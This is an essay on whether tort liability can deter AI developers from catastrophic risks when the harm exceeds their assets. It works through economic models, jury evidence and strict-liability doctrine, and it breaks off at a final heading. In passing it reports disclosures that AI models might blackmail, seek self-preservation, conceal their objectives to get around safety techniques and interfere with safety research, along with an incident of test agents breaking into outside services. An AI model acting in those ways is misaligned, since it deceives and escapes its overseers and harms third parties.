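# Liability for catastrophic AI harms that no firm could pay for

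## How liability deters, and why it weakens when the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm that one wrongfully or dangerously causes to others. Victims enforce it through private lawsuits. It covers car accidents, medical malpractice, dangerous products and nearly every other private wrong except breach of contract. Besides compensating victims, it gives a firm that expects to pay for harm a reason to prevent some of it. This deterrent effect is limited because no firm can pay more than it owns plus what its insurers will contribute. Once a possible harm exceeds that sum, a larger one would cost the firm nothing extra.

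The limit that a firm's assets place on its liability now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Whether tort law can influence a firm that knows about such a risk and goes ahead, and how lawmakers would have to change the law, depends first on how liability influences firms in ordinary cases.

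### Damages, fault and harm to outsiders

A court that finds a defendant liable orders it to pay damages. *Compensatory damages* cover the harm the plaintiff suffered. In theory, they leave the plaintiff indifferent between having both the injury and the money and having neither, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview. Courts add *punitive damages* to compensation to punish or deter. American courts reserve them for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness.

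Under *negligence*, the usual rule, a defendant pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. The economist Steven Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Weil gives another example in *Your AI Breaks It?* If your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation however good the cage was.

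Economists justify liability rules by pointing to the harm a product can do to people who neither make nor buy it. A buyer and a seller agree on a price that reflects the product's production cost and its value to the buyer. If the product might injure a stranger, the price leaves out that risk because the stranger takes no part in the bargain. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats it as the core policy problem of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, because the developer and its customers gain while other people may get hurt.

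Liability gives people a reason to consider the harm they might do to others. A driver who will have to pay for hitting a pedestrian has a reason to stop texting at the wheel and to skip trips that are hardly worth making. This works for concentrated harm, where a victim can identify the person responsible. For exhaust fumes, which hurt everybody slightly, Weil prefers a tax. He finds liability particularly attractive for AI because nobody yet knows which steps make an advanced system safe, and liability leaves the developers, who have most of the expertise, to work that out at their own expense.

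### Shavell's model

Start with a firm rich enough to pay for anything it does, and suppose that strict liability applies. Three quantities describe its problem. The firm spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, steeply at first and then less so. The accident, if it happens, does harm *h*. *Expected harm* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, *p*(*x*)*h*, and so the total cost to everyone, care included, is

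*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Society does best where this sum is smallest. That means spending on care until another dollar would reduce expected harm by only a dollar, which is the condition 1 + *p*′(*x*)*h* = 0. A strictly liable firm pays for its care and also pays *h* whenever the accident happens, so it wants to minimise the same sum and chooses the right amount of care without being told to.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, asked what happens when the firm's assets, *y*, are smaller than *h*. Some lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* only if it has nothing at all. Shavell uses the term for anyone unable to pay the full damages a court could award, which brings in very large companies as well as penniless drivers. He gives the example of a party with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. Losing that case costs $30,000, and losing a case for a million would cost $30,000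 too. Such a firm minimises a different sum,

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*,

and it stops spending on care where 1 + *p*′(*x*)*y* = 0, as Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write it in their simpler version of the model.

Since *y* is less than *h*, the firm stops too early, and the two equations give a measure of how early. The last dollar it spends on care takes one dollar off its own expected payment while taking *h*/*y* dollars off expected harm. So a firm whose assets equal a tenth of the harm will turn down any further precaution that prevents less than ten dollars of harm per dollar spent. Shavell proves that under strict liability care shrinks as assets shrink, and that below some level of assets the firm takes no care at all. (The problem is milder under negligence, where a firm that takes due care escapes liability entirely.)

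Besides taking too little care, a judgment-proof firm may engage in a dangerous activity when it should not, or too often. The activity is socially worthwhile only if its benefit to the firm, *b*, exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. But the firm goes ahead whenever *b* exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, because it can lose no more than its assets, *y*. Shavell's illustration is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, simply because it could never lose more than the $100 million. The utility may also spend too little on running the plant safely, but that is a separate mistake and can call for a separate remedy, such as a regulator ordering it to train its operators. Even if the utility obeys every such order, it does not bear all of the expected harm that remains, so it still has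 too much reason to build.

The firm in this model knows its own risk and decides what to do by multiplying *p*(*x*) by what it could lose. The model is therefore a good description of a developer that knowingly accepts a risk, but a poor description of one that has failed to notice it.

### A $10 trillion harm and a $1 trillion firm

A hypothetical AI developer with $1 trillion in assets is about to deploy a system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one million people. At $10 million per death, roughly the value that US regulatory agencies use, the harm would come to $10 trillion. This example is not taken from published work. Weil told AXRP that courts tend to award somewhat less per death, largely because tort law does not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. The difference hardly matters here, because the developer could pay all the awards only if they averaged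 $1 million or less per death.

If a developer with $1 trillion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. The developer's expected liability is only $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than its assets, so it leaves the other $9 billion out of its calculations.

Suppose the developer could halve the risk by taking a $3 billion precaution, such as another six months of testing or a more expensive way of confining the system.

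| | Everyone together | The developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Net result | gain of $2 billion | loss of $2.5 billion |

The developer declines, and it can do so without being reckless and while agreeing with its critics on every number in the table. A moderately richer firm would make the same choice, because halving the risk is worth $3 billion to a firm only if it has at least $6 trillion at stake. Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500, was worth $5.1 trillion in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

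Liability that is limited by the developer's assets also distorts the decision to deploy. With the precaution, the system costs society $8 billion in care and expected harm. Without it, the system costs the developer $1 billion. If deployment is worth $6 billion to the developer, it will deploy the system even though it shouldn't. If deployment is worth $12 billion, the developer should deploy the system with the precaution, but it will deploy without it. These thresholds count only the developer's own gain, as Shavell's model does. The threshold should be lower for an AI system that benefits its users or the public far more than they paid for it.

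Shavell's model leaves out a further loss of deterrence because it assumes that care changes only the probability of an accident, not its size. Suppose the developer could install a containment measure that doesn't change the odds of a disaster but cuts the death toll from a million to 200,000. The harm falls from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, and expected harm falls by $8 billion. Expected liability stays the same because the developer would be bankrupt either way. When the harm exceeds a firm's assets, liability gives the firm no reason to make a disaster smaller unless it can reduce the damage to an amount it could pay.

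Economists have found one effect that can lead a judgment-proof firm to take more care. Shavell treats care as effort, such as a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the firm's assets. In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that much care costs money, and that a court can't take money the firm has already spent. Miceli and Segerson explain that each dollar spent on care reduces what the firm can lose in an accident by a dollar. If the probability of an accident is *p*, that dollar of care effectively costs the firm one dollar minus *p*. When this discount is large enough, the firm may take more care than is best for society. The discount is 50 cents per dollar for a firm with an even chance of causing an accident, but only about a tenth of a cent for the hypothetical developer. On the $3 billion precaution it is worth $1.5 million. Beard's correction therefore matters for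 firms that have accidents often, but it barely changes Shavell's conclusion for rare catastrophes.

### Harms that someone can pay for, and harms that no one can

The developer and its insurers have enough money to pay for some possible harms, and for these, liability works more or less as it does for the rich firm in the model. In 2024, Weil believed that insurance policies tended to top out at about $10 billion, which would cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million per death. By adding its own assets, the hypothetical developer could cover roughly 100,000 deaths.

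The risk past that point is *uninsurable risk*, where the harm is so large that no court could collect the full damages from the firm or any insurer. Victims can still sue and win, but they have to share whatever money there is. In the million-death case, which is in this category, they would recover about ten cents on the dollar. Anthropic conceded in its share prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

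The largest harms, such as human extinction or a collapse that left survivors without courts, would leave no working legal system. Expected liability for such a harm is zero under any law, because there would be no one to sue or no one to order payment. The developer's assets would still become worthless, and its own people might die. Weil grants that this prospect would matter to them, though much less than the deaths of eight billion people should. But the developer would suffer the same losses under strict liability, negligence or no tort law at all, so liability adds nothing to what it already stands to lose.

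How much this matters depends on where the expected harm lies. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, holds that most of it lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible, including both uninsurable harms and those that end the legal system. In an example he gave on the podcast, a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, the first risk carries an expected harm of $1 billion. The second carries $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. A developer with $1 trillion would expect to pay $0.1 billion for the first risk and nothing for the second, or about an eighth of a cent per dollar of combined expected harm.

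Multiplying a per-person figure by the whole human population is crude, and people who study AI disagree by orders of magnitude about the probabilities. But even if the chance of extinction were zero, which would eliminate the $80 billion, the developer would still expect to pay only a tenth of the remaining $1 billion.

### What a trillion-dollar developer could actually pay

A trillion dollars is a reasonable stand-in for the size of a leading AI developer in late 2026, measured by what investors think it is worth. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by 6 November. Its valuation in March was $852 billion. Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to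 Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The next day its value reached $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and finished near $1.75 trillion.

No court could collect these sums after a disaster. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the price comes from the small portion that changes hands. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is based on $11 billion of actual money, less than one per cent of the total. Anthropic's public offering covered about a twentieth of its shares. The number of shares is also open to argument. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation includes stock options and restricted stock, and without them it was about $1.1 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

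Share prices also reflect hopes of future profits, which a catastrophe would quickly damage. Much smaller events can also lower share prices. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but scaled back during a fall in AI shares, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributed to worries about spending on data centres and new obstacles to building them. When Anthropic's shares began trading, the Nasdaq, where many technology companies list, had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A developer whose system had just killed a million people could try to pay its victims by issuing new shares, but it would have to find buyers that week, when its most valuable asset might be the model that caused the deaths.

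Cash is a better guide to what victims could reach. At the end of June, Anthropic held more of it than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on his blog thezvi, cites a figure of $131 billion on hand from the prospectus. The company's own proceeds from the November share sale and a $26 billion private placement together add roughly $105 billion, bringing the total to about $236 billion, before anything it has spent in the meantime. That would cover a little over 2 percent of a $10 trillion harm.

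Victims may have to share a firm's assets with its other creditors. In an amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026), substantially all of them for computing and infrastructure (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). These are mostly promises to buy computing capacity in later years, not debts like a bank loan. In a bankruptcy, however, suppliers could claim for broken contracts and would probably rank equally with the victims. A firm can also put its risky activity in a part of the business that owns very little, a possibility that Miceli and Segerson mention in passing.

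The valuation still measures what the shareholders stand to lose, but not how much of that loss is due to liability. Shareholders who could lose $1 trillion have a reason to care about a 1-in-1,000 risk whether a court takes the money or the market wipes out the value first. Suppose the market wipes out 80 per cent of the hypothetical developer's value before the first judgment. The shareholders still lose everything if the harm occurs, so their expected loss is still $1 billion and the $3 billion precaution is still a bad bargain for them. But the courts can reach only the remaining $200 billion, so liability accounts for just $0.2 billion of the expected loss. The shareholders would face the other $0.8 billion even if there were no tort law.

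## Which decisions liability can change when a risk is known or unknown

A developer may know that its AI system is dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims the developer did not intend, and could do enormous harm, but deploy it anyway because the profit is worth the risk to the company. Liability can influence that decision by raising the amount the developer expects to pay. It can't directly influence a developer that has missed the danger, because a firm that puts the chance of disaster at zero expects to pay nothing, however large the damages would be.

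On AXRP, Weil gave an example of a gamble that a developer could knowingly take. A system has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and an even chance of earning $100 billion. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $80 billion and the expected profit is only $50 billion, so the gamble is bad for the world as a whole. A developer with $1 trillion in assets would still accept it, because it weighs the same $50 billion against an expected loss of $1 million. Explaining the danger more clearly would not change this developer's decision, but charging it $80 billion for the risk before the disaster would, if there were a legal way to do so.

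### Giving developers a reason to look

Liability can affect an undetected risk indirectly, by making it worthwhile to search for problems. Suppose the hypothetical developer has found nothing wrong with its system but thinks there is a 1-in-100 chance that it contains a hidden flaw. Such a flaw would have a 1-in-10 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, so the overall risk is 1 in 1,000, as before. If the flaw exists, a testing programme has a 50% chance of finding it, and fixing it would cost $20 billion, mostly from delay.

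| | Everyone together | The developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from leaving a flaw in place | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Cost of fixing it | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Gain from finding and fixing it | $980 billion | $80 billion |
| Chance that testing finds a flaw | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Most that testing is worth | $4.9 billion | $0.4 billion |

So the developer has some reason to test, but less than a tenth as much as it should, and it has no reason to test if the repair is expensive enough. For example, the only way to remove a flaw might be to scrap the model, at a cost of $200 billion. That would still be worth doing for everyone else's sake, but the developer would lose only $100 billion in expectation by leaving the flaw in. It would therefore deploy the model whatever the tests showed, so it gains nothing by running them.

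A developer might deploy a system that seemed safe given everything anyone could have known, and it might still kill everyone. Weil told AXRP that no policy short of banning such systems would prevent this, and that it is too much to expect policy to solve what is really a technical problem.

### A developer that trusts its own low estimate

Many developers will fall between full knowledge and ignorance. They know that some experts consider the risk serious, but they disagree with them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Weil's example of the opposite view was Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who Weil said did not really believe in existential risk.

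Suppose the experts are right that the hypothetical developer's system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, but the developer estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000. By its own estimate, its expected liability is $10 million instead of $1 billion. Halving the risk would then reduce that liability by $5 million, while the precaution needed to do so would still cost $3 billion.

Removing the limit on the developer's assets would not help much. With unlimited money, it would expect to pay $100 million, and halving the risk would be worth $50 million to it. The asset limit cuts its expected payment by a factor of ten, and its low estimate of the risk cuts it by a factor of a hundred. Together they reduce the expected payment to a thousandth of the true expected harm of $10 billion.

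A developer this confident gives other people's views no weight. If it thought there was even a one-in-ten chance that the experts were right, its estimate would rise to about 1 in 9,000 and its expected liability to $109 million, eleven times as much. That still wouldn't persuade it to spend $3 billion, but the size of the increase is a good reason to doubt developers who know of the disagreement and don't change their estimates at all.

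AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Weil whether the main problem might be that developers misjudge the risk. Filan said many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 per cent, which is high enough that a developer's own potential losses should deter it, so one that carries on may have the facts wrong. Weil replied that a catastrophe is orders of magnitude less bad for the company than for the world. He also asked whether people put the chance that high for a specific system, and Filan allowed that they might mean AI development in general. But Weil accepted that liability alone would do less to restrain a company whose leaders dismiss the risk.

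Weil's answer is to require liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, so he expects it to be more cautious than the developer. An insurer that agreed with the experts would charge at least $10 million to cover the first $10 billion of the developer's liability for the disaster. The developer would consider $100,000 a fair price, but it would have to pay what the insurer charged or not deploy.

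Insurance corrects the developer's estimate only for the harm the policy covers. On a $10 billion policy, halving the risk would save the developer $5 million in premiums. If a policy covered the whole $10 trillion, the savings would exceed the $3 billion cost of the precaution, but nobody could sell such a policy. An insurer may also be cautious without knowing how large the risk is. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that insurers might lack the expertise to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

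Courts would sometimes need to estimate the risk themselves. Weil wants juries to charge developers for disasters that nearly happened, and a jury could do this only by deciding what the developer should have thought the risk was. Awarding compensation doesn't require an estimate, since a developer whose AI has killed people owes the same amount whatever the odds were. When juries do have to estimate the risk, Weil expects each side to bring experts who contradict the other's. He thinks juries can make large mistakes without undermining developers' incentive to reduce risk, as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low. He adds that regulators would have a harder job, because they would need to know what to do about the risk as well as how big it was.

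### Do juries punish firms for knowing?

Some evidence suggests that juries lean against firms that studied a risk before accepting it. If so, liability could discourage firms from looking for problems, even though it is supposed to reward them for looking.

The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford hurried into production to compete with imports and began selling in 1970. Its fuel tank was about six inches in front of the rear bumper. Another car hit a Pinto from behind and the Pinto caught fire, killing Lilly Gray and severely burning her young passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A California jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, still the largest of its kind in US legal history according to EBSCO, and an appeal court upheld it in 1981.

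People mostly remember the case for a memo in which Ford's staff estimated that safer fuel systems would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137 million in all. They estimated that the systems would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries a year, which they valued at $49.5 million. Grimshaw's side gave a copy of the memo to the journalist Mark Dowie before the trial, and Dowie wrote the exposé that made the car notorious, *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977).

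Ford's cost-benefit memo was about fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. The popular version mistakes it for a decision to let Pinto drivers burn. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* repeats the claim that Ford rejected an $11 change to the Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis. The memo's values for deaths and injuries came from the federal road safety agency and were low by modern standards. At today's value of $10 million per death, even after adjusting for inflation, the 180 deaths alone would have outweighed the cost.

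The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors hold this sort of analysis against a company. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident, varying whether the company had analysed the risk beforehand and, if so, how. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost, even if its analysis was sound. They also awarded larger sums against a company that put a higher value on life, as government agencies do, because they used its figure as a starting point for the award.

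Viscusi's real-life example was a 1999 case against General Motors over severe burns to the passengers of a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi writes that a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages partly because the company had compared the fire risk with the cost of changing the design. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) also covers disputes over risk analyses at Ford and one at Chrysler.

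His other experiments look worse for an AI developer. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, reports that potential jurors made particularly large errors when a loss was improbable but very big, as an AI catastrophe would be. State judges did better. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial, and that mock jurors could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

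The 2000 experiment may not predict how real juries would treat a developer, because its participants answered individually, whereas a real jury hears weeks of evidence and then argues about it. MacCoun thought the result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy, and some participants may have had the Pinto in mind. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes a related claim by Viscusi and Reid Hastie that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages. The participants may also have understood the economics and not cared. Many people think a company that knowingly let someone burn deserves more punishment than one that never considered the danger, and courts broadly agree, since they require malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

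Viscusi's own research gives a reason to doubt that firms respond much to these awards. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998) compared the four US states that did not allow punitive damages with the rest. From 1988 to 1992, the four had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people. States that allowed punitive damages but did not let companies insure against them had 10.8, and the difference was not statistically significant. Viscusi concluded that punitive damages do not deter. If he is right, they may not do much to deter risk analysis either. But four states are a small sample, Exxon partly funded the research, and routine chemical accidents may be a poor guide to how a company would behave if it feared an award in the billions.

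Under strict liability, knowing about a risk increases what the hypothetical developer pays only if it owes punitive damages and still has money to lose. If its system kills a million people, it goes bankrupt whether or not it wrote a memo about the risk. For smaller accidents, it owes the same compensation with or without the memo.

Even so, a small penalty could be enough to stop the developer from testing. In the earlier example, testing was worth $0.4 billion to the developer. If the tests cost $0.3 billion, the developer comes out $0.1 billion ahead. Suppose the test records add 2 percentage points to the chance that a jury, after a lesser accident, makes an award as large as the one against General Motors. That wipes out almost all of the gain, and if the records add any more to that chance, the developer would prefer not to test.

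### Making ignorance expensive

One remedy is to hold developers liable for what they should have known. Weil's proposal already does this by having juries decide what the developer should have thought the risk was. A developer that skipped the obvious tests would then owe as much as one that ran them and deployed anyway. But victims would have to prove what a test would have found when nobody ran it, which is difficult, and experts who disagree about the risk will probably disagree about that too.

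A legal duty to test before deployment would produce the evidence in advance and make lawsuits easier. Weil told AXRP that a firm that breaks a binding safety regulation is automatically negligent under US law, while ignoring voluntary guidance, such as standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would only be evidence of negligence. Filan suggested that developers might have to submit their models to an outside organisation, which would raise an alarm about dangerous ones. Developers could not then avoid learning about a danger by choosing not to test for it.

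But a duty to test doesn't stop juries from punishing developers for what the tests reveal. If lawmakers require testing without removing that penalty, developers have a reason to choose tests that satisfy the regulator but are unlikely to find anything. Viscusi's results suggest that better jury instructions would not solve this. Letting judges set the awards might help more, since judges made fewer of these mistakes.

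### What developers have put in writing

Developers already publish much about the risks of their own systems. They often release a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, contains some unusual ones.

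Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company, outside researchers and regulators have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. It warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee it will identify every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

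A plaintiff's lawyer could quote the warnings in Anthropic's filing in court, but they prove less than they seem to. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a risk, so it has a strong reason to list too many. Anthropic also presented its warnings about blackmail and self-preservation as concerns about advanced future systems, not about Claude today. Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that the filing downplays existential risk and mentions it only briefly and in the passive voice. Such wording makes it hard to tell who at the company believes what.

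A general fear about AI also does not amount to knowledge about a particular system. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is a guess about the whole technology. To show that Anthropic accepted a risk when it released one model, a plaintiff would need to know what its tests of that model found, how dangerous its staff thought the model was, and which precautions they considered and rejected. A system card might supply the test results, but the rest would have to come from internal documents, which a firm has a reason not to write if it fears juries.

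Anthropic's prospectus describes reasons the company might fail to notice some risks. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Anthropic expects that its ability to measure the models' alignment may decline as a result. Claude also does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could interfere with the work meant to detect it.

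A risk can be both accepted and undetected. A developer that deploys a system knowing its tests may miss a hidden flaw has accepted the risk of that flaw without having detected one. Liability can directly influence the decision to deploy by giving the developer a reason to wait for better tests, provided the developer believes the flaw might be there.

### Rivals

A developer might take a risk it dislikes because it expects a competitor to take it otherwise. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will not slow down on its own and says it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to help build their successors. Anthropic also warned investors that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures.

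A liability rule that covers every developer helps, because careful firms no longer compete against firms that ignore the harm they might do, but it doesn't remove the reward for being first. Suppose two developers each have the 1-in-1,000 risk and could halve it with the $3 billion precaution, which takes six months. If the law could make both pay for all the harm they cause, the precaution would save each of them $5 billion in expected liability, or $2 billion after its cost. A developer that would lose more than $2 billion in profits to its rival by waiting six months would still skip the precaution.

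When a developer skips a precaution to release before its rival, much of its extra profit comes from sales the rival loses, so society may gain little from the hurry. Liability makes each developer pay for the danger it creates, but each still gains by taking the other's sales. If that gain is large enough, both would skip the precaution, even though both would be better off if both took it. An agreement or regulation that made both wait would address this more directly, because neither would fall behind the other.

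Rivals that the rule does not bind are a bigger problem. After taking the precaution, a developer bound by the rule still has $5 billion in expected liability to recover from its customers. If those customers leave for an equally dangerous system whose maker pays nothing and takes no precaution, expected harm returns to $10 billion. The bound developer can then argue, with some justification, that the rule made everyone less safe.

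How much liability affects a developer's decisions depends on whom victims can sue and where the defendant keeps its money. A foreign developer that sells in a large market usually has assets there that a court can seize, even if it built the system elsewhere. Weil told AXRP that a worldwide ban on advanced systems would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce. He said some of the same criticism applies to liability, though he thinks liability is much easier to achieve. Liability would have the least effect on a developer whose system does harm abroad while its assets and customers stay at home, under a government that shields it.

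## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

An AI developer's liability for an accident depends on what the victims can prove. American courts might judge the developer under negligence, product liability, or strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

### What victims have to prove

Victims suing for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that they suffered a loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose researchers test a model's capabilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. The company's duty would hardly be in dispute, because everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property.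 The main dispute would be over breach, and each side would bring evidence about how other companies contain dangerous tests, what experts recommend and whether the company broke any safety law.

Economists like the test for breach that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, the hypothetical developer was negligent when it turned down a $3 billion precaution that would have prevented $5 billion in expected harm. In a real trial, though, the victims would have to identify the precaution and persuade a jury that it would have worked. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI systems are so complex that victims may fail to prove negligence even when the developer probably made a mistake.

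American courts faced a similar problem with mass-produced goods, and in the 1960s they began holding manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. They still do for manufacturing defects, but for design defects many courts now require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that this test is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

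Lawsuits over AI models would mostly be about design, because every copy of a model is the same. To describe a safer alternative to a misaligned model, victims might have to know how to align it, which the developer may not know. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls this the alignment problem "viewed from a liability perspective". Victims would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and his co-authors thought most courts would not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. A federal judge in Florida has since let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

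Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, victims must show that the activity qualifies as abnormally dangerous, that it caused their injury, and that the injury is of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. They don't have to prove a mistake or a defect.

### From a flooded mine to a frontier model

The doctrine comes from an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but failed to seal them properly, and water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn held him liable because a person who brings something likely to do harm onto his land is responsible for the harm it does if it escapes. The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural"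 uses of land.

American courts take their version largely from the Restatements, summaries of the law that the American Law Institute publishes for judges. They aren't binding, but judges often follow them. The tests have changed over time:

| Restatement | Which activities qualify |
|---|---|
| First (1938) | "Ultrahazardous" ones: uncommon activities with a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care cannot eliminate |
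| Second (1977) | "Abnormally dangerous" ones, which judges identify by weighing six factors: the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger |
| Third (2010) | Uncommon activities with a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care |

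Training a frontier model is uncommon. Weil points to the enormous computing power it takes, which only a handful of companies can afford. Millions of people use the resulting models, but using a model is a different activity from building one, much as riding a train is different from running a railway.

Weil expects the dispute to be over whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, thinks strict liability fits because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do. The hypothetical developer's risk ought to count as highly significant because the expected harm is $10 billion, even though the odds are only 1 in 1,000. However, a court would first have to accept those odds, and experts disagree about them. It would also have no past AI catastrophes to consider, while judges who ruled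 on reservoirs and dynamite had seen floods and explosions.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) relies on an incident from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro argues that safeguards for such systems will always be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain however careful developers are.

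His example is weaker than it looks, because he also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. That suggests carelessness, which negligence already covers. A federal appeals court drew this distinction in 1990, after thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because somebody's carelessness had probably caused the leak, and ordinary care would have prevented it. Victims would have a stronger argument that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous if the accident happened at a company that had taken every known precaution.

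Other parts of the doctrine could defeat a claim even if the court accepted the risk. Under the Second Restatement, a judge might decide that AI's value to the community outweighs its danger. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally required a risk of physical harm, which would exclude most data theft and financial loss. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* contrasts AI with dynamite, which does damage of a predictable kind. If nobody can predict what kind of damage a model will do, victims will find it harder to show that their injury came from the danger that made the activity abnormal.

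Courts also rarely apply this kind of strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their hands, according to van der Merwe and his co-authors. A developer arguably keeps control of a model it runs on its own servers, but gives up control of one it publishes for anyone to download. If courts took that view, a developer that published its model would have the better defence.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors say that courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Legislators could do so instead, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

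### The case for strict liability

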